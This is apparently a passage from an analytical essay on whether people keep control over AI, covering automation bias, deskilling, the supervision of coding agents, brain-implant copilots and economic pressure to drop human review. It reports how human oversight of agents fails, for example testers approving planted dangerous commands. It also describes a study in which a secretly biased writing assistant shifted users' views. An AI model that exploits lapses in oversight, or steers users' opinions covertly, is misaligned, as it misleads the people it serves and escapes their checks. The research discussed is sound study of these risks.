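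### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists would follow a machine when the evidence against it was on the screen. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions for the ten training images were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

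| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. Reading the images was the whole task, so these radiologists were not complacent in the sense of failing to look. The suggestion seems to have changed what they thought they saw, or at least what they were willing to write down.

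The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm this would do in a clinic. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images, far more often than a hospital should accept from a real product, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Five people are too few to say much about very experienced radiologists. The main comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between having a suggestion and having none, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better overall without the AI. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories.

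### Colonoscopists before and after AI arrived

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and doctors used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

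They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, though the true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

If this was deskilling, it happened quickly to people with years of practice. But the study was observational, and no comparable group of doctors went without AI over the same period. Critics pointed out that the centres became much busier after the AI arrived, performing 1,382 examinations with or without it. Fatigue or haste, rather than AI, might explain why doctors found fewer adenomas, and the patients might have differed too.

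In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, which adds to the doubt. Either their own detection had weakened too much for the software to make up the difference, or a change in the workload or the patients had lowered detection both with and without the AI.

Even if the AI had a real effect, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when none appeared. On Heydari's distinction, that would be a fall in effort, and it might disappear quickly if the doctors had a good reason to search. To find out, researchers would have to test the doctors repeatedly while they were trying hard. They would also need similar doctors who had never used the AI, because a test without AI shows only what someone can do now, not what they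 could have done if they had never used it.

Hospitals that measure only how much an AI helps could miss a decline in performance. In Heydari's example, performance with the AI falls from 90 to 85 and performance without it falls from 80 to 70, so the AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15.

### How people supervise AI agents

Software offers far more data about people supervising AI, because companies can record what their users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people used the coding agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked permission for each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work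 after an instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

According to Anthropic, new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic regards the experienced users' approach as a form of active monitoring. Similarly, someone who has supervised a learner driver for a year probably gives fewer instructions and is better at judging when to take the wheel.

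Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, gives this some support. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. People who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices. They handed over more work and still got better results. The researchers could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. Experts rescued 15% of their sessions that ran into trouble, while novices rescued 4% of theirs.

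This doesn't settle the matter. An AI judged each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people who supervise well would tend to count as experts. Interruptions also rise partly because users who no longer approve each action in advance can't stop the agent by refusing, and have to interrupt it instead. And people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

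A count of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people missed. Only some of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample were about catching mistakes. Of the total, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help.

In 2026, Anthropic planted errors to measure how often people miss them. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A classifier, a separate program that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

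Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. People probably look harder when their own work is at risk. But the stakes were equally low at the start and the end of a session, so low stakes don't explain why testers got worse as it went on.

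By the published counts, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the classifier still lets 11% through, but agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior.

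Many users had already reached the same conclusion on their own. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A company that relies on step-by-step approval should judge it by what its staff actually do, rather than assume they read every request.

Experienced users seem to be complacent about single steps but fairly attentive to the overall direction, and they still reject many plans. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it may preserve much of their influence over what the agent builds. It protects them less against a harmful step inside a good plan, such as publishing a confidential report because the internal drive is not working. Anthropic's classifier blocked such a step at the company.

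The study of agent autonomy also has two less comforting findings. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Oversight was therefore more common where less could go wrong, probably because nobody can approve every step of a long job. And as tasks in Claude Code became harder, the agent's requests for clarification grew faster than people's interruptions. This works well when the agent detects its uncertainty. When it is confidently wrong, it is unlikely to ask, and the person may have got used to waiting for its questions.

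### A model of dependency

Nobody has followed people long enough to see how years of using a machine that is usually right would affect them. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict this with a model inspired by *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. The aphid supplies much of what the bacterium needs, and over some 200 million years the bacterium's genome has shrunk from about 4,300 genes to about 580. It can't recover the lost genes, so it can no longer live outside the aphid.

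The model has two quantities that change over time. H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at this rate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign represents learning. People learn faster if they already have some skill, and they learn only from the work they still do, 1 − D. The number α sets the speed of learning, and ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill relearn a little. The last part represents forgetting, which happens at rate β and gets faster as people delegate more.

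In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is above their own and when others around them delegate. This creates a loop in which people delegate because the AI is better, lose practice, fall further behind and delegate more, even though each step is reasonable for the person taking it.

In simulations of 100 people, the loop has little effect until the AI gets close to human level, and then capability collapses:

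| AI capability (K) | Human capability (H) where it settles |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The fall is steepest near K = 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. Changing the model's other settings moves this threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92. They place real systems on this scale by dividing an AI's score by a human expert's on four tests, including the American medical licensing and bar exams. GPT-4 reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023. That score probably reflects skill at exams more than ability to do a job, since much stronger models still fell short of Epoch's standards for its staff in late 2026.

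Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people must do 20% of their work without AI, or one day in a five-day week. With K at 0.90, this raises the capability at which people settle from 0.159 to 0.305, still less than a third of full capability. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but readers could easily mistake that for keeping 92% of full capability. Even with 40% of work done without AI, people reach only 0.53.

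All of these figures come from equations. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to real studies, but they set one number from one observation in each field, so the match is not evidence for their model. For doctors, they chose a rate of 0.02 per week to reproduce the 21% fall over 12 weeks that Budzyń reported. At that rate, a doctor who delegated everything would keep only about 35% of their ability after a year, and no study has observed a loss like that. For pilots, they treat the 38% who failed an awareness test as a 38% loss of ability, but the share of pilots who fail a test doesn't measure how much ability they have lost.

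Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits well with few parameters, but many other things changed in those schools over the same 20 years, and they accept that the data can't establish a cause. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis". Simpler models of forgetting predict a gradual decline, followed by recovery once the AI is gone.

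The comparison with bacteria is weakest on whether the loss is permanent, because people can relearn a skill from books, recordings and teachers, while a bacterium can't look up a gene it has lost. The model represents all these ways of relearning with a single parameter, ε. When Park and colleagues raise ε from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery takes 28 units of time instead of 78. So whether a society could get a skill back may depend less on how many people still use it than on whether anyone can still teach it.

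Park and colleagues tested a possible defense of delegation, that people who hand over one skill are free to build another. They found that moving the freed time to a second skill raises total capability slightly, but only while the AI is weak at that skill, and that both skills collapse once the AI is good at both.

### Remedies and what they achieve

Practising without the machine is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying in quiet phases of a flight. Park and colleagues cite studies of pilots that give some reason to expect this to work, because the pilots kept the hand skills they still used but lost some of the mental skills they had left entirely to automation.

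Better evidence comes from a field experiment with students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), discussed by Heydari and by Park and colleagues. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 interface later scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never had it. A tutoring version of the same model, which gave hints instead of answers, removed most or all of that loss. So students could keep using the AI as long as it left enough of the thinking to them. But they were learning something for the first time, and an experienced doctor trying to keep a skill may need a different kind of practice.

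Experiments with planted errors test attention more directly. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The people who checked least were the most likely to miss bad advice, which supports the idea that complacency can lead to automation bias.

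An organisation can also keep planting errors after training. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that contain serious mistakes, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. This would show whether reviewers catch the mistakes. If they don't, the agent is more independent in practice than its owner claims in its policy. The guidance also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, but these are weaker evidence. A reviewer can wait 30 seconds and then approve a proposal unread, and a low rejection rate may only mean that the proposals are good.

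Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors for reviewers to find carries some of the same risk unless reviewers learn afterwards which errors were planted. It also doesn't make real errors more common, so catching each one still takes many hours. If one item in 1,000 has a real error and each item takes two minutes to check, raising the share of errors a reviewer catches from a tenth to half cuts the time per real error caught from 333 hours to 67.

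Answering before seeing an AI's advice works against automation bias, since the machine can't influence a judgment the person has already written down. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whom Heydari cites, tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The designs reduced overreliance but took more effort, and people tended to like the most effective ones least. Adding explanations is more popular but less useful. In another experiment Heydari cites, explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations without helping them tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

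Answering first requires the person to do the whole job. If it takes 20 minutes to diagnose a case and two to check a diagnosis, answering first takes ten times as long. A hospital could ask doctors to answer first in a random one in 20 cases, which would average one minute per case across all cases. The doctors would get regular practice, and the hospital would get an estimate of the AI's error rate that didn't depend on which errors somebody happened to notice.

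That won't work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because nobody could work through them independently in a reasonable time. For such cases, Bainbridge advised making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. A coding agent that worked only as fast as a person can read code would be much easier to supervise, but it would lose most of the speed that people use it for.

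## Whose decision it is when the machine completes or shapes the thought

Someone who reviews an AI agent's code can at least see which part the agent wrote. This is much harder with some brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), because an AI processes the person's signal before it becomes a movement or a sentence. The result may be exactly what the person had in mind, or something the AI rated as likely and the person let pass.

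### Copilots that guess the goal

The most direct way to control a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface is to steer every movement, which keeps the person in charge but is slow and tiring. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes two ways to reduce the effort. The system can infer which object the person wants and fetch it by itself, or it can combine the person's commands with its own predictions throughout the movement.

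UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an AI "copilot" built by engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles. The user wears a cap that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. A neural network extracts patterns from the signals, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating movement from noisy measurements, works out which way the user is trying to move. A second AI uses a camera to infer what the user is trying to reach and helps them reach it. So the user gives a rough direction, while the copilot guesses the destination and makes part of the movement.

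Three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down tried the system. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that the unimpaired participants hit targets on a screen 2.1 times as fast with the copilot as without it, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. He also used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions in about six and a half minutes, with a 93% success rate. He couldn't complete that task without the copilot.

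Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved, thinks that the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". In his comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), he says the hard part is identifying the goal, since the movements that follow are fairly predictable. He may be right, but the gain in speed can't show that users kept control, because the experimenters had set the goals. A better test would be to feed the copilot random signals in place of the user's. If it still put most of the blocks in the right places, the user would have contributed little. Fernández also notes that the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life, where a copilot might have to choose among dozens of objects.

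What happens after a wrong guess depends on how the system blends the two sets of commands. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give a common formula:

movement = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Many systems raise α as their estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain. Suppose a person using a robotic arm wants the cup on the left, but the machine predicts the cup on the right and α is 0.75. If both commands are equally strong, the arm moves right at half speed (0.75 − 0.25) while the person pushes left as hard as they can. The arm will move left only if α drops below 0.5.

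A well-designed system would treat the person's resistance as evidence that it had inferred the wrong goal. But if it also infers the goal from the arm's position, moving the arm toward the wrong goal could increase its confidence in that goal. A stop command that bypasses the blending of the person's commands with the machine's would let the person halt the arm, but they still might not get the cup they wanted.

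Collier and colleagues had 24 people guide a robotic arm with a joystick at different values of α, the weight given to the machine. As α increased, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control. Their feeling was accurate, because at α = 1 the joystick affected only the arm's speed, not its direction.

When participants could set α themselves, they used a dial that started at 0.5. The average α was close to 0.5 in just over half of the trials, and in two-thirds of the trials participants did not move the dial during the task. The designers' default, rather than a preference for equal shares, may therefore have determined how much control many participants kept.

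### Words that a language model fills in

Speech implants rely on a different kind of guess. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the UC Davis results. As the user, a man with ALS, tries to speak, a decoder estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then search a 125,000-word vocabulary for the most likely sequence of words. When the brain signals are ambiguous, the choice of words depends on what people usually say in English.

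This usually helps, but it should work least well when he wants to say something unusual. The mistakes can also be hard for a listener to spot. For example, he rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", but it is grammatical, if odd.

The system was over 99% accurate in sessions where he repeated sentences shown on a screen. In nearly two years of his own conversations, he marked 53.3% of 183,060 sentences as exactly right and corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% mostly correct and left them as they were, so nearly 48,000 sentences differed a little from what he had tried to say. He kept control of them in that he knew what he had meant and could decide when a sentence was close enough.

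Antonio Regalado reported in *This patient's Neuralink brain implant gets a boost from generative AI* (2025) that Bradford Smith, the Neuralink participant with ALS, had used the chatbot Grok to draft replies and considered himself responsible for their content. The UC Davis user can compare each sentence with the one he attempted, but someone who asks a chatbot for a reply may have had no sentence in mind. They can then judge only whether they are willing to send the reply, and they might have been equally willing to send a quite different one.

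### Inner speech and the need to confirm

A speech implant also has to leave out words the user never meant to say. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that current implants don't read private thoughts because they record from the motor cortex, where the brain prepares movements. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, report a finding that gives reason to doubt this. In four people with paralysis or severe speech impairments, words they only imagined saying produced motor cortex activity much like that of attempted speech, but weaker.

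Three of the participants tried a system that decoded imagined sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. Two of them also tried it with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate rose to between 26% and 54%. They preferred imagining speech to attempting it because imagining took less effort.

The researchers then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One participant memorised a row of three arrows, and a decoder identified their directions better than chance, apparently because she was silently repeating them. When two others counted coloured shapes, the numbers decoded from their brain activity tended to rise as the count went on. But when Kunz and colleagues asked people to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, so the implants picked up only fragments of private thought.

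Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For people who attempt to speak aloud, they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked well on recorded data. For people who prefer to use inner speech, they added a lock that opens only when the user thinks of a keyword. In a live test with one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had thought of the keyword 98.75% of the time, an error rate of one in 80. The UC Davis user communicates about 400 sentences a day. If he had to unlock the system for each one, it would make about five mistakes a day at that rate, some of which might reveal words he wanted to keep private.

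The keyword shows that a person wants to say something, but not that the decoded words are the right ones. Jiang argues that people must also recognise the words and accept them as their own. Law and ordinary life depend on attributing statements to people who meant to make them and can answer for them. A decoder might detect a dislike of a colleague before the person has decided whether it is fair or whether to mention it. Calling that signal the person's opinion would take those decisions away from them.

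Confirming a sentence adds about a sixth to the time the UC Davis user takes to say it, even if he changes nothing. His average sentence has about 11 words and takes him about 11.5 seconds. The newer version of his system then typically takes 1.2 seconds to settle the wording of a short sentence, and he rates it by looking at a button for half a second to a second.

The delay would matter more with a faster implant. At a normal reading speed of 238 words per minute, reading 11 words takes 2.7 seconds, and pressing the button brings the total to 3.2 seconds. Even an implant that decoded whole sentences instantly would therefore allow only about 200 confirmed words per minute. That is somewhat faster than ordinary speech, but far less than the gain Musk hopes for. Someone could go faster by skipping the reading, but then the machine would speak for them without their knowing what it said.

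### Assistants that change the writer's mind

A person can confirm every word and still end up with a text that doesn't reflect what they thought beforehand. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For some of these participants, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for others, that it is bad. The assistant tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

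Participants accepted suggestions word by word, with a key press or click, and could ignore them or ask for new ones. So they had all the control that a confirmation step can give. Even so, the side the suggestions favored considerably affected both what participants wrote, as rated by 500 independent judges, and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strongly biased assistant and a topic few people have fixed views on, so the effect might be smaller with an ordinary assistant or a topic such as abortion. The survey also came soon after the writing, so some people may have answered in line with what they had just written without changing their minds for long.

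*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the effect extends to other topics. In two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, people's attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. Warning them about the bias did not reduce the effect, so staying alert may not be enough to protect people.

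People may feel more confident when an AI misleads them. In an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice cut participants' accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%.

A writing assistant can influence people only through words they can see, but an implant that stimulates the brain gives them nothing to read or reject. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that some experimental implants for depression already adjust mood-related circuits in response to brain activity. A patient with severe depression may want exactly that, and can discuss the result with a doctor. But if the same device also helped the patient make decisions, they would be judging its advice in a mood it had helped create.

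### Would the AI be "me"?

Advocates of merging might answer that this worry assumes the AI is separate from the person. If the AI were truly part of the person, its influence would be no more worrying than that of their own memory.

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument for counting outside aids as part of the mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. It meets three conditions: he always has it with him, can easily consult it and automatically trusts what it contains. They also suggest a fourth, that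 Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they are less sure it is necessary.

A personal AI could easily meet the first three conditions, but it would fail the fourth whenever it came up with something new. If the fourth condition is necessary, most of the thinking in an advanced hybrid would not belong to the person. If it isn't, the AI's conclusions could count as the person's beliefs before the person had heard them, and someone whose AI did nearly all the thinking would count as a brilliant thinker.

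Something can be part of a person's mind without being under their control. A phobia is part of a person's mind, for example, but they may be unable to do anything about it. Otto's automatic trust in his notebook also makes him easy to mislead. If somebody changed an address in it overnight, he would walk to the wrong street and feel that he was relying on his own memory. A company that updated a personal AI could do the same to millions of people at once. Clark and Chalmers could fairly reply that people seldom check their biological memories either, which supports their view of what a mind is but gives no reassurance about who controls it.

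The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive a deep merger with AI. In *Artificial You* (2019), she examines the view, which she finds in Kurzweil's work, that a person is a pattern of information and can survive as long as the pattern continues. She objects that a computer could copy the pattern twice, and two separate beings can't both be the original person. Enhancement also changes the pattern, and nobody knows how much it can change before the person is gone. Schneider also warns that microchips might not support consciousness. Someone who replaced more and more of their brain to keep up with AI might therefore die and leave a capable successor who remembered being them.

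Schneider's argument is strongest against replacing parts of the brain. Musk's plan adds a layer and leaves the brain in place, so the original person would probably still be there, though perhaps contributing very little. If she is right about more radical mergers, the original person would not survive to have any influence.

The claim that the AI would be "me" also uses "me" in two senses. Suppose the biological part of a hybrid would prefer to stop a project, the machine part calculates that it should continue, and the project continues. If "me" covers both parts, then I decided to continue, and I would also have decided to stop if the project had stopped. In this sense I can never lose control, whatever happens to the biological part. If "me" refers to the person who agreed to the implant, whether I kept control depends on how often I get my way in such conflicts. Advocates need the second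 sense to reassure someone considering an implant today, but saying that the AI is "me" establishes only the first.

### Steering and merely endorsing

Two people may approve every text that their assistants write, although one directs what the text says and the other merely endorses it. Researchers could tell them apart by recording each person's view beforehand and then randomly varying the assistant's position. The hypothetical figures in this table show how often the finished text would favour a new tax.

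| Person's view beforehand | Assistant's position | Person who steers | Person who merely endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 95% | 95% |
| For | Against | 85% | 25% |
| Against | For | 15% | 75% |
| Against | Against | 5% | 5% |

For the person who steers, their own view makes a difference of 80 percentage points to the text, and the assistant's position makes a difference of 10. For the person who endorses, their own view makes a difference of 20 points and the assistant's position 70. When the assistant already agrees with them, both people get the same results, so someone could stop steering without noticing until an update changed the assistant's position.

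People's immediate feeling of control is a poor guide to whether a decision was theirs. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people play a simple online game in which a computer announced a direction and then moved a character to win or lose points. Players either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to get a random one. The researchers measured players' immediate sense of control by asking them to estimate short time intervals, because people tend to perceive less time between an action and its result when they feel they caused the result. By this measure, players felt they had caused the computer's announcement but not the character's movement, even when they had chosen the direction.

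When the researchers asked them directly, however, players generally said, correctly, that they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, but not if they had only pressed the space bar. The game was very simple, but the result suggests that people can judge their own part fairly well if they stop to think about what they specified. A person who tells an assistant to argue against the tax because it would hurt small shops has specified a good deal, while someone who asks for a post about the tax and presses "accept" is closer to the player who only pressed the space bar.

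A person who steers can still change their mind because of something an AI shows them, like the person choosing a café in Fourati and colleagues' example. Telling the person how the AI chose its suggestions, then seeing whether they keep their new view, is one way to distinguish this from manipulation. In the social media experiment, someone who had learned a convincing fact about online bullying might be more likely to keep their new view than someone who had just gone along with the wording. This check would be less reliable with an implant that could also influence how the person reacted to the disclosure. The person would need a record of what they had wanted before the implant was switched on, and someone outside the hybrid to compare it with what they wanted now.

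## Whether competition leaves room for a slow human decision

Nearly every way of keeping a person's influence takes time. Someone with a speech implant needs about three seconds to read and confirm a sentence, and a doctor who diagnoses a case before seeing the AI's answer may need 20 minutes. If the machine speeds up and the person doesn't, most of the wait will eventually be for the person.

### When the person becomes the slowest step

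Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes and the whole job takes about 65 minutes. The review still takes an hour, but its share of the total time rises from 10% to 92%.

| Speed of the machine | Time for the whole job | Person's share of the time | Gain in speed from dropping the review |
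|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 92% | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 99% | 112 times |

Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. Few managers would risk a serious mistake by skipping the review to save one hour in ten. But if the machine becomes 100 times as fast, the job takes about 65 minutes, and skipping the review would make it 12 times as fast. Buying an even faster machine hardly helps while the review stays, because another tenfold speedup only cuts the job to 61 minutes.

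Programmers already face this problem. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls human review the next bottleneck in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now produce about eight times as many lines of code a day as they used to, because they direct and review the work instead of typing it. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if the lines need reading, an engineer who spends no more time on review than before can give each line only about an eighth as much attention.

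People can also use AI to speed up their own part. The AI evaluation organisation METR ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that gave participants eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. It randomly assigned each participant an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. If the hour of review shrank in the same proportion, it would take 33 minutes, but the person would still account for 86% of the job's total time.

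Hiring more reviewers helps people keep up with the volume of work. About 11 could match the faster machine, which finishes a job every 5.4 minutes, but each job would still take over an hour. That delay hardly matters to a hospital planning next year's rota, but it could be disastrous for a company whose network is under attack.

Review can sometimes come after a result is in use. OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics on October 6, 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That works for manuscripts, which are easy to withdraw, but a drug has to be reviewed before a patient takes it. When review has to come first, a firm under competitive pressure can drop the human reviewer, or it can treat the reviewer's time as its scarcest resource and pay more for it.

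### Why a scarce human step can become more valuable

The economic case for paying more starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Excellent work on the rest of the shuttle couldn't make up for the seal. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study production of this kind, where the qualities of the separate tasks multiply:

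quality of the product = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker in the model divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

In a simple illustration, a job consists of drafting and reviewing, and its overall quality is the quality of the draft multiplied by the quality of the review. A worker has ten hours, and each hour adds 0.1 to the quality of whichever task gets it, up to a maximum of 1. Splitting the time evenly gives an overall quality of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine drafts at quality 0.6, the worker can spend all ten hours on the review, and the overall quality rises to 0.6. Even a machine that drafts at 0.3, worse than the worker's 0.5, raises the overall quality to 0.3.

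Now suppose the machine's drafting improves from 0.6 to 0.9. The last hour of human review then adds 0.09 to the product instead of 0.06, so that hour is worth 50% more. This is how Gans and Goldfarb can conclude that workers' income may rise under partial automation. A firm also has a reason to keep the slow reviewer, because a bad review would now spoil a better draft.

The argument depends on the machine being unable to review well. Suppose a machine can draft at 0.9 and review at 0.8. Replacing the person lowers quality from 0.9 to 0.72 but makes the work much faster and cheaper. A heart valve maker should probably keep the person, while the publisher of a free newsletter might not. If the machine's review reaches 1, the person adds nothing to quality. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models how AI spreads through an economy, likewise finds that production depends entirely on capital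 once every task is automated.

Firms could drop human review suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs as sequences of steps and finds that automating one step pays better when an AI can also do the steps next to it, because the AI can then run through them as a block. The gains arrive only once the AI's quality passes a threshold. On this account, a firm may have no good reason for years to remove a human review between two machine steps, until a modest improvement in AI makes removing it very profitable.

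How long a human bottleneck can last depends on why machines can't do the task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if work on that task also does, or if an extra unit of that work becomes limitlessly valuable. With limited computing power, people may keep such work because automating it costs too much. With unlimited computing power, the paper's argument for lasting human labour requires at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. Reviewing a document isn't physical, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A patient's consent to an operation might remain a human task, but only because doctors and courts insist that it come from the patient.

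People may not have much control even when a project can't proceed without them and they are well paid. An expert reviewer, for example, can earn a high salary for catching errors in projects that somebody else chose. Reviewers have bargaining power while they are scarce, because they can threaten to stop reviewing, but they lose it as soon as a machine can replace them.

### How much people still steer AI research

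AI companies are a good place to look for this pressure, since they compete fiercely and use their most capable models on their own work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI already wrote most of its production code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* similarly reports that AI generates three-quarters of new code across Google and developers then review it.

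The 88% is a share of code changes, so correcting a typing error counts as much as redesigning a training method. It also counts an engineer who wrote half of a change the same as one who typed a single helpful sentence. It leaves out decisions that never become code, such as which model to build. To learn how much the steering matters, the company could let agents finish a random sample of changes alone, in a copy of the codebase, and have engineers compare the results with the steered versions without knowing which was which.

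Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, also concludes that AI research had not significantly accelerated from end to end. By late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October figure may therefore be going out of date.

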